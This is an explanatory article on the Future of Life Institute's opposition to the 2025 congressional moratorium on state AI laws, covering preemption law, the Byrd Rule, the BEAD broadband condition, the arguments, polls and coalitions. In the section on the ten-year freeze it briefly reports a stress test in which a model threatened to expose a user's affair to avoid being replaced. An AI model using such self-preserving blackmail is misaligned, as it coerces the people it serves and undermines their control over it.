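# The Future of Life Institute's campaign against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

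## What would the moratorium have done to state AI laws?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. In 2025 it was part of a broad coalition that opposed a moratorium proposed in Congress, which would have stopped US states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July 2025.

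### Preemption and the budget route

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption can result from a conflict between two statutes, or Congress can write it explicitly into a statute. The moratorium did the latter, as *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), a guide by two of its supporters, Frazier and Thierer, explains. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

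An ordinary bill to that effect would have needed 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a procedure dating from 1974, lets a bill on spending and taxes pass by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of such bills. Two of the rule's six tests, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), mattered here. A provision fails if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue nor the "terms and conditions" under which the government spends or collects money. It also fails if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can object on these grounds, and if the objection is upheld, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. In practice, the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority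 normally drops any provision she finds in violation of the rule.

### The House text

The moratorium began in Section 43201 of the House bill, archived as AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). One subsection would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. The next would have barred every "State or political subdivision thereof", including counties and cities, from enforcing laws that regulate AI. Congress and federal agencies could still have made rules.

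The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws. Legislatures could still have passed them, though Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that they would. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists dozens of statutes she thought at risk. It was less clear whether the ban on enforcement also covered lawsuits between private parties. The civil rights lawyer David Brody argued that it did in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (2025). In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held a state court to constitutional limits when it applied state libel law in a private suit. By the same logic, a state court that hears a negligence claim against an AI company is enforcing state law. The moratorium's list of exceptions gives his argument some support, because it names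 "civil liability" among the burdens that states could not ordinarily place on AI.

The moratorium would have covered state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It defined an AI system as any tool, hardware or data system that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. Its definition of an automated decision system was broader and included processes derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or "data analytics" whose "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, would "materially influence or replace human decision making". A bank's credit-scoring formula fits that description, whether or not anyone would call it AI. Brody concluded that the phrase amounts to "any meaningful use of a computer". That is about the broadest possible reading of "simplified output", but even a narrower one would cover much more than chatbots.

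An earlier version, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) of 11 May, had covered any law "regulating" these technologies. The version that reached the floor covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". The interstate commerce condition may have spared the rules that a state sets for its own agencies. New Hampshire, for example, forbids its agencies to use AI to manipulate or surveil the public. Iskandar Haykel, in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the moratorium was unlikely to void that law, because the law does not appear to affect interstate commerce. Cantwell disagreed and put the law on her list. She read the moratorium as sparing a state's rules for AI that it develops itself, but not its rules for buying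 and using commercial AI.

The moratorium would still have let states enforce laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its permitting and procurement. States could have imposed substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, data handling or documentation, only if federal law imposed them or a "generally applicable law" imposed them in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions. Fees would have had to be reasonable, cost-based and no harsher on AI than on comparable systems. A separate clause, which the House Rules Committee added late, exempted any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. A spokesperson for the Energy and Commerce Committee told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the changes were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on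 state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

The ban would have started on the day the bill became law and run for ten years, whether or not Congress wrote its own AI rules. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, almost entirely along party lines, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025).

### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

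The House text had little chance under the Byrd Rule. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), Gabriel Weil pointed out that nobody could seriously claim that upgrading one department's computers required a nationwide ban on enforcing state AI laws. He compared the moratorium with the minimum wage increase that Democrats tried to pass through reconciliation in 2021. The parliamentarian found that measure's sizable effects on the federal budget merely incidental to a change in labor policy, and the moratorium's link to the budget was much weaker.

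On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, published a version meant to get around this. Its full text appears in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). Cruz moved the moratorium into the statute behind the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which provides $42.45 billion in federal grants to states for high-speed internet. He added $500 million to the program, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and barred the Commerce Department from committing funds to any state that did not comply with the moratorium. A promise not to enforce AI laws could now be treated as a condition of a grant. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) also attributes the change to an expectation that the House's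 blanket ban would probably fail.

The moratorium clause in the 5 June draft was broader than its sponsors advertised. It applied to every "eligible entity", which means every state, and did not mention taking money. In *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, therefore interpreted the clause as a flat ban with an added funding penalty, which seems right given the wording. A later draft, which the committee published on 25 June under the name "temporary pause", narrowed the clause to states to which Commerce committed BEAD money after the bill became law.

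The parliamentarian cleared the measure on the weekend of 21 and 22 June, which meant it could pass with a simple majority, according to Axios's *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025). The public learned her reasons only secondhand. Axios (2025) reported that it helped that the Congressional Budget Office now attributed a small budgetary effect to individual parts of the section, and that the draft set aside $25 million for purchasing agreements on AI infrastructure.

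The remaining dispute was over how much money a state would risk by keeping its AI laws. Commerce had already "obligated" the original $42.45 billion, or legally committed it to the states, but had not yet released most of it. Cruz's office said that the pause bound only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell responded with the example of Utah, which had AI laws and a BEAD allocation of $317 million. She argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Utah would have to certify compliance even if it wanted none of the new money, could not pass its $317 million on to broadband providers until it did, and might lose the whole sum if it refused.

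Two lawyers, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, gave the most precise reading in *The AI Moratorium* (2025). They agreed with Cruz that the spending condition applied only to new money. But the draft also let Commerce take back grants from any state out of compliance, with no limit on which grants or when. A state that accepted any part of the $500 million and then broke the moratorium, even by mistake, could lose all its BEAD funding. A state that declined the new money was safer, unless Commerce found some other reason to withdraw its old grant and then offered it back with the moratorium attached. Bullock and Arnold also thought companies could probably sue to block a state's AI law without waiting for Commerce to act, because courts had allowed such suits under a similarly worded airline statute.

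Whether states could realistically refuse the "voluntary" condition depended on how much funding was at stake. Split evenly, $500 million comes to about $10 million a state. A legislature might well give that up to keep its AI laws, but it would be very unlikely to give up $317 million.

The parliamentarian reopened her review and on 27 June allowed the provision only if it applied solely to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The Center for American Progress judged in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that a new draft released the same day met nearly all the objections about previously allocated money. Arnold and Bullock, in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), thought the 30 June text still had the problem. Cruz's and Cantwell's offices were still contradicting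 each other that day about a late compromise that cut the moratorium to five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. The Senate removed the provision the next morning, before the question was settled.

### Four laws under both texts

The table shows how the wording would have affected four kinds of state law. The Senate column applies to a state that has taken the new money and is therefore bound by the moratorium.

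| State law | House text | Senate text of 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| California AB 2013 | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Virginia deepfake law, criminal part | Enforceable | In doubt |
| Virginia deepfake law, civil part | In doubt | In doubt |
| General consumer protection statute | Probably enforceable, but disputed | Probably enforceable, on firmer ground |

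The version of Colorado's 2024 AI Act then due to take effect in February 2026 required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Both laws single out AI and impose the kinds of duties named in the exceptions, and neither is meant to promote the use of AI. Haykel rated both as likely void. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, accepted this result and assumed that it would at a minimum cover AI-specific standards for data handling and documentation. Under the Senate text, at least as Cruz read it, a state could have avoided the moratorium by declining the money.

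The moratorium's effect on deepfake laws is harder to determine. Virginia's, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to use synthetic media for fraud or defamation and also lets the person depicted sue for damages. The House's criminal-penalty clause would have preserved the criminal part but not the right to sue. The Senate text of 5 June had no such clause, so the criminal part could have been preempted too. Haykel nonetheless called preemption of the civil part only "possible", because it depended on whether tools for making synthetic content generally fall within the definitions of AI. Discussing a Wisconsin law on synthetic media in political advertising, he raised a further defense, that such laws regulate what AI produces rather than AI itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against imitations of their voices, had another possible defense, since it amends an older and more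 general statute on the use of a person's likeness. Haykel could not tell whether a court would have looked at the amendment alone or at the whole statute.

Lawyers disagreed most about ordinary consumer protection statutes, which forbid deceptive business practices without mentioning AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the moratorium, told a House hearing that states could still use such laws against AI companies. Frazier and Thierer agreed, because a ban on deception applies to a chatbot just as it does to a brochure. They added that courts often presume against preemption when a statute is ambiguous.

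Brody thought the drafting defeated that intention. The House text joined its exceptions for civil laws with "and", so read literally, it exempted a law only if the law existed mainly to promote AI, treated AI like everything else, and charged only fair fees. A consumer protection statute would fail the first condition because legislators didn't pass it to promote AI. Brody noted that changing "and" to "or" would not have solved the problem, because any law without an AI-specific fee would then have escaped the moratorium. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee memo against the provision, makes a different objection to the general-law exception. It argues that if the definition of AI covers nearly all modern software, there is no non-AI system with "comparable functions" to use as a benchmark for equal treatment. Weil also doubted that the text exempted general laws.

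The Senate draft dropped the comparison and exempted requirements under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", which answers the memo's objection, but it kept the "and". Still, Brody's reading would give the general-law exception almost no effect, and judges are usually reluctant to read a clause that way. Most courts would probably have let a state sue an AI company for plain deception, but settling the question could have taken years. The law firm Goodwin was already telling clients to expect litigation over many state laws in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation*.

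### How many laws and bills

The numbers quoted in the debate differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they measure different things. Frazier and Thierer report that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were introduced in the United States in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Most bills never become law. The consumer group Public Citizen found at least 200 laws already in force that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Totals of 130 laws or 75 measures may be consistent with both figures, because legislatures enact far fewer laws in a single year or session than are in force overall. California alone enacted 42 AI laws between 2015 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed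 Trump agenda bill provision*.

The number of state AI laws affected also depends on what counts as an AI law. Public Citizen's list included rules for autonomous vehicles. According to Cantwell, 17 states had privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated profiling, and she expected the moratorium to block those provisions but leave the rest of each law in force. A count of every law the moratorium would have affected would include those 17, while a count of laws about AI would not.

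## Why did FLI oppose the moratorium, and what did its supporters answer?

FLI opposed the moratorium in interviews, public statements and its newsletter between May and July 2025. Its spokesmen were Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, and Max Tegmark, its president and an MIT professor. They argued that Congress offered nothing to replace the state laws, that states were already protecting people, that ten years was too long for such a fast-moving technology, and that the moratorium would give large companies too much power.

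### Nothing in place of the state laws

Van Beek told the Washington Post that under the moratorium "a nail salon in D.C. would have more rules to follow" than AI companies, a line the Future of Life Institute reprinted in *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025). A nail salon must have a license and meet hygiene standards, on top of the consumer and employment laws that apply to every business. The moratorium would have stopped states from setting comparable requirements for AI, and Congress had no replacement ready.

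Supporters answered that many laws would still have applied to AI companies. Frazier and Thierer listed civil rights law, product recalls, liability for defective products and bans on deceptive practices. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". They also pointed out that Congress had preempted state law before without writing new rules. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from keeping companies out of the telephone business, and a 1998 law stopped them from singling out online commerce for taxes.

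General laws mostly help after someone has been hurt. A customer deceived by a chatbot can sue, but a ban on deception doesn't require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. That gap matters a great deal to FLI, which is concerned with large-scale risks. The precedents also support the moratorium less than they seem to. The Federal Communications Commission still regulated telephone companies after 1996, while no federal agency had a comparable role for AI, and a ban on internet taxes doesn't remove anyone's protection against a dangerous product.

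### Protections already in force

The Future of Life Institute also warned that preemption would prohibit "local protections that keep our families, jobs, and communities safe". It gave no examples, but the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) has several. Utah restricts advertising by mental health chatbots to their users. Other states require AI companions to disclose that they aren't human, or forbid pornographic deepfakes. FLI's claim about jobs has less support. Perhaps the best example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the law on voice imitations.

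Supporters replied that AI crosses state lines, so one state's rules affect everyone. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They argued that the bill would have let one state dictate AI development for the whole country, because so many leading models come from California. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, told a House subcommittee that companies everywhere would have to comply with the most aggressive state's rules.

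This argument is good when applied to rules for building models, but much less convincing for Utah's chatbot law, which a company can probably follow in Utah without changing its product elsewhere. Thierer himself suggested leaving AI development mainly to the federal government and letting states punish harmful uses under general laws. The moratorium would have blocked AI-specific state laws on both development and harmful uses.

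Ted Cruz answered that the protections people cared about would survive. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, his late June text did not affect "tech-neutral laws", including those on privacy and children's online safety. His compromise with the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn went further and exempted some kinds of law by name, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

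Maria Cantwell thought that condition would negate the exemption. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she predicted that social media companies would call any effort to stop them from addicting children an undue burden. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, saw the same problem with the ELVIS Act, noting in a comment published by the Senate Commerce Committee that the law's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. The same is true of most laws against a particular misuse of AI, so the exemption would have given the least protection to the laws it was meant to save.

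### A ten-year freeze

Van Beek objected to the moratorium's length, saying it would let companies "run wild" and leave the country "completely unprepared" for foreseeable problems. In an interview about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Tegmark said researchers were much closer to building it than to controlling it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a New York Times essay quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He described a stress test in which Anthropic's latest model learned that a user planned to replace it. The model had access to the user's emails and threatened to reveal his affair unless he dropped the plan.

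Supporters thought rapid change was a reason to wait. Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group that opposes restrictive AI regulation, told Senate leaders that the moratorium would give Congress "breathing room" to develop national standards. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this argument most fully in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025). He argued that while a technology is new, companies can exaggerate its dangers without being caught, and that some do so to win laws that hold back open-source competitors. He added that regulators eventually learn better, citing the European Union, which relaxed parts of its AI Act after passing it.

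Ng's American examples count against his argument, though, because California and Texas both corrected course without a moratorium. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Texas legislators narrowed their AI bill to specific applications before it became law. Ng also conceded that ten years was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested a pause of about two years that covered only the worst proposals. In a Progressive Policy Institute paper, *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, Fung (2025) preferred a three-year moratorium enacted through ordinary legislation.

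The moratorium did not require Congress to use the time to pass its own AI rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that sponsors state AI safety bills, argued in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* that the moratorium would take away "all leverage" for bringing AI companies to the negotiating table. The precedents that Frazier and Thierer chose aren't reassuring either, since Congress made the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes permanent in 2016, and a 2004 moratorium on federal rules for commercial human spaceflight runs until 2028.

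Cruz's second reason for not letting states act in the meantime was competition with China. If the United States lost the AI race, he said, "the Chinese communists will have the dominant economic position" for a generation, according to The Daily BS's *Ted Cruz Fears GOP Senators' Attempt To Scrap Provision In Trump's Megabill* (2025). He compared AI with the early internet and credited President Clinton's light regulation in the 1990s with helping American companies overtake European ones.

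The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on how much state laws slow American companies down. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that backed Cruz's provision, wrote that the country "is winning the global AI race today", when dozens of state AI laws were already in force. Supporters could fairly respond that they were worried about the thousand bills still pending. Opponents also wanted to beat China. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a Republican whom the Future of Life Institute quoted with approval, wrote that the country wouldn't win if it sacrificed people's health and safety. Amodei supported restricting exports of AI chips to China, which doesn't require blocking any state law.

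### Who would gain power

Tegmark called the moratorium "a power grab by tech bro-ligarchs" (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*). After the Senate vote, he said that the heads of AI companies admit they can't control their systems "and yet they demand immunity from any meaningful oversight" (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*).

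Cruz said almost the reverse. He argued that regulation would drive out small companies and let "Big Tech giants corner the market", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Kevin Frazier worked through an example in Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move*. He supposed that three pending bills became law:

- California's SB 813 would have set up private bodies to certify AI models and applications according to their plans for reducing risk.
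- Rhode Island's S.B. 358 would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries that their systems caused to people other than the user.
- New York's RAISE Act would have required written safety protocols and yearly outside audits for frontier models.

Frazier argued that Google or Microsoft could pay lawyers to deal with all three, but that a small lab or a university team would have to take the money from research.

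Small companies would face that cost only if such bills pass and apply to them. The RAISE Act, in the form that takes effect in January 2027, applies its safety-framework and incident-reporting requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Colorado's AI Act is a better example for Frazier's side because it covers ordinary businesses that use AI. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed it, warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers", and he later endorsed a federal moratorium.

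The supporters' two complaints are also in some tension. If companies follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, as Thierer expected, they face one demanding set of rules, which may be too strict but is not really a patchwork. The patchwork problem is worst where state laws contradict each other, or where each state requires its own audits and paperwork.

The companies' preferences don't settle who would have gained from the moratorium. OpenAI and Google had argued for blocking state AI laws, and the moratorium was a top priority for Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. If state rules protected large companies from competitors, those companies would have less reason to lobby so hard against them. However, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in smaller companies, wanted the moratorium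 just as much. Large and small companies alike would welcome lower compliance costs. Tegmark's word "immunity" was an overstatement, since general laws would still have applied to some extent. His charge is more persuasive as a point about who makes decisions, because without state or federal rules, each company would have decided for itself how much safety testing was enough.

### Preemption with and without a federal standard

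Van Beek's nail salon comparison is a strong argument against removing state laws without replacing them. It doesn't apply once Congress has passed a strong federal standard, because AI companies would then have their own rules to follow. Some opponents of the moratorium said they would welcome preemption on those terms. Calvin said he would be "the first to be very excited" about strong federal safety legislation that preempted the states. Pye (2025), a libertarian, wrote in *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* that preemption would be easier to understand if Congress were moving toward considering its own framework.

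Amodei made the most specific proposal for federal rules. He wanted a national transparency standard that would require AI developers to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies along with their plans for reducing risk, and disclose what they had done in response to test results before release. Until Congress acted, states could pass similar narrow transparency laws, which the federal standard could then supersede. He called the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws "understandable" but said a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds".

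Thierer didn't think the moratorium was ideal either. He preferred outright preemption, according to the R Street Institute's *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*. In May 2025 he and Frazier had recommended that Congress set a uniform national standard and expressly override conflicting state rules, and fall back on a moratorium if that proved too hard. They were open to light federal requirements, such as minimum transparency standards for some frontier systems, but called these details "secondary" to taking the power to regulate away from the states. By September Thierer had a fuller plan, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the safety of frontier models, with whatever extra authority and funding Congress gave them.

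Amodei and Thierer could therefore both have supported a bill that combined federal transparency rules with preemption of state laws on frontier models. They disagreed about which should come first, and about what would happen if Congress preempted the states and then never wrote the rules. Thierer could accept that outcome because he thought general laws covered most harms, but Amodei could not. Congress's record supports his caution, since critics of the moratorium pointed out that Congress had passed no significant new technology rules in decades, as Perrigo and Chow reported.

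FLI's other arguments would count against some federal standards but not others. If Congress preempted every state AI law in exchange for a transparency rule for frontier developers, the argument about local protections would still hold, because that rule would do nothing for a patient using a mental health chatbot in Utah. The argument from speed counts against any standard that Congress can't readily update. Tegmark's complaint about power would be much weaker if the standard let someone outside the companies check their work.

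### Did the public oppose the moratorium?

Tegmark said there was "massive bipartisan opposition" to letting AI companies run amok. Three polls from May and June 2025 offer evidence on whether voters agreed, but all three had sponsors with a position on the issue.

| Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, Echelon Insights | 1,022 registered voters, mid-May | 59% opposed putting the ten-year ban in the budget bill |
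| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | 763 people who voted in 2024, 18 June | 55% opposed, 18% supported, 27% not sure |
| TechNet, Morning Consult | 2,065 registered voters, 3–4 June | 71% preferred one national policy, 29% preferred 50 state policies |

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that was campaigning against the moratorium, reported its polling in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The most striking result was that 81% of voters agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". This is weak evidence of opposition because the statement argues for only one side, in terms few people would reject. The finding that 59% opposed the provision is more informative, although the announcement only paraphrases the question, and some respondents may have been reacting to the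 budget bill rather than to the AI provision. Republicans opposed the provision by 50% to 31%.

The Institute for Family Studies wasn't neutral either, since its scholars had criticized the provision, but YouGov's question was much plainer. YouGov asked whether people were for or against a bill in Congress to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The word "block" may have reduced support for the moratorium, but the question didn't mention children, deepfakes or Big Tech, and opponents still outnumbered supporters three to one. Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points. Since 27% were unsure, many voters had probably not thought about it before.

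TechNet, a technology industry group, got what looks like the opposite result in its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). Morning Consult asked people to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no option for both or for "don't know". Just before that, it had asked about China winning the AI race and whether a national standard would help America set standards for the world. It then asked nine more questions, most of them about the drawbacks of differing state laws, and repeated the original one. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 76%.

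In its questions, TechNet did not mention a ten-year ban or say that Congress had no national policy to offer. A voter could consistently want one national policy and oppose blocking state laws before that policy existed, which was roughly Amodei's position. When Echelon Insights asked about regulation by both the states and the federal government, 73% wanted both. The polls support FLI's claim that most voters with an opinion disliked the moratorium, but they don't show that voters would reject preemption combined with a federal standard.

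Two of the sponsors polled again in November 2025, when Congress was considering preemption in the annual defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) found that voters opposed using that bill to block state AI regulation by 57% to 19%. TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) found 75% support for a single national policy.

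## What did FLI do, and why did the Senate vote 99 to 1?

FLI's public campaign against the moratorium was fairly small. It released a video ad, its staff spoke to reporters, and it signed a coalition letter to senators the day before the vote. Other groups did most of the organizing, and the outcome probably depended more on Republicans in the states and the Senate than on any advocacy group.

### FLI's part in the campaign

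After the vote, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed its work on the moratorium in its newsletter, which had more than 44,000 subscribers. Before the vote, it had released a video ad warning of the dangers of federal preemption. FLI did not give the ad's cost, and no figure seems to be public. For comparison, a new group, the Alliance for Secure AI, began a six-figure ad campaign in the Washington area on 30 June, according to QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). In February 2026, FLI promised an initial six to seven figures for each state in a new campaign (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

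Van Beek gave his nail salon line to the Washington Post and a longer interview to the Washington Reporter while the Senate was still considering the provision. Tegmark also criticized the moratorium before the vote, but his comments to TIME came afterward, so they can't have influenced it.

FLI's list also included *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025), a talk in Singapore by FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, about how technology companies lobby. He gave it on 22 April, almost three weeks before the House committee published the moratorium. He told an audience of AI researchers that the companies' lobbyists distracted officials with minor issues, such as a tax credit for training data-center ventilation engineers. He said they also portrayed any regulation as surrender to China and tried to stop states from acting. As evidence of the last tactic, he cited the companies' submissions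 to a White House consultation. Many warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", which he called code for states passing their own laws.

The talk shows that FLI already expected a push for preemption before there was a bill. Brakel was less accurate about which companies would support it. He named Anthropic among those whose lobbying worried him, and its chief executive later argued publicly against the moratorium.

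FLI also paid the law firm Dentons to lobby on AI policy. Congress.wiki, a website that compiles lobbying disclosures, puts the total at about $450,000 through March 2026, an average of about $90,000 for each of five quarterly filings. No separate figure was found for April to June 2025, the quarter of the moratorium fight. The total covers lobbying on AI policy in general and may leave out lobbying by FLI's own staff.

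Coalitions sent Congress at least five letters against the moratorium. FLI signed the one dated 30 June.

| Date (2025) | Lead organizers | Sent to | Signers | Did FLI sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress | House leaders | More than 140 | No |
| 21 May | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Congressional leaders | 77 | Unclear, as the announcement has no list |
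| 25 June | Demand Progress | Senate | More than 140 | No |
| 27 June | Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media, Young People's Alliance | Leaders of both chambers | About 140 | No |
| 30 June | Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Senate | More than 130 | Yes |

FLI added to the confusion in its newsletter, where it quoted the 30 June letter but credited it to "140+ organizations".

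Two of the letters that FLI didn't sign came closer to its own concerns. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the May letter to House leaders, warned that AI could aid cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the production of biological weapons. Its signers repeated the warning in a June letter to the Senate. The letter that FLI signed focused on children, artists and consumers, and left out such risks.

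### The rest of the opposition

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, drew its signers mostly from unions, civil rights organizations, consumer groups and the arts. By 25 June, before Cruz and Blackburn had announced a compromise, Demand Progress and its allies were telling senators that there was "no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable".

The child-safety letters drew more conservative signers. Common Sense Media (2025) announced the first on 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill. By late June the signers included the Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian conservative group, as well as the NAACP and the American Federation of Teachers. A Republican senator could more easily listen to that coalition than to one of unions and environmental groups.

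Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Accountable Tech and Public Citizen also started a petition. It collected more than 25,000 names in its first two weeks, MacKenzie reported for ARI in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. By 17 June the total had passed 60,000, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). By then Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports were helping to coordinate the effort, and ten other groups supported it. Common Sense Media did not name FLI as one of the groups involved.

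State officials were harder for Republican senators to dismiss. The 260 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the moratorium came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Forty attorneys general warned that the moratorium would keep them from protecting consumers. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, President Trump's press secretary in his first term, led 17 Republican governors, most of the party's governors, in asking congressional leaders to remove the provision. The conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed it, according to Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

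Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The Logos & Sofia coalition, a working group of faith leaders, objected that the moratorium would leave decisions about AI mainly to large technology companies.

### Companies and the White House

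The moratorium's supporters had more money and better access to the administration than its opponents. According to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Google, Amazon and INCOMPAS, a trade group for internet and telecommunications companies, also supported it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a Senate hearing in May that he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with 50 different sets of rules.

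Axios (2025) reported that Meta spent about $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. That is more than 60 times FLI's average quarterly payment to Dentons. Issue One, a campaign group that signed two of the June letters, put the combined lobbying spending of eight technology companies at $36 million for the first half of the year. These totals cover all of the companies' federal lobbying, including on taxes and trade, so they indicate lobbying capacity rather than spending on the moratorium.

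### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Cruz had the parliamentarian's approval by the last weekend of June, but he didn't have the support of all Republican senators. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that four of them, including Marsha Blackburn, had vocally opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate. Axios reported that Republican opponents valued their own states' AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. The grants were at risk because Cruz had tied the moratorium to BEAD to get it past the Byrd Rule.

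Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus voted to strike the provision, four Republicans would be just enough to make a majority of 51. If Blackburn sided with Cruz, the total would fall to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. This count is rough, because other Republicans could have moved in either direction, but it explains why Cruz negotiated with her.

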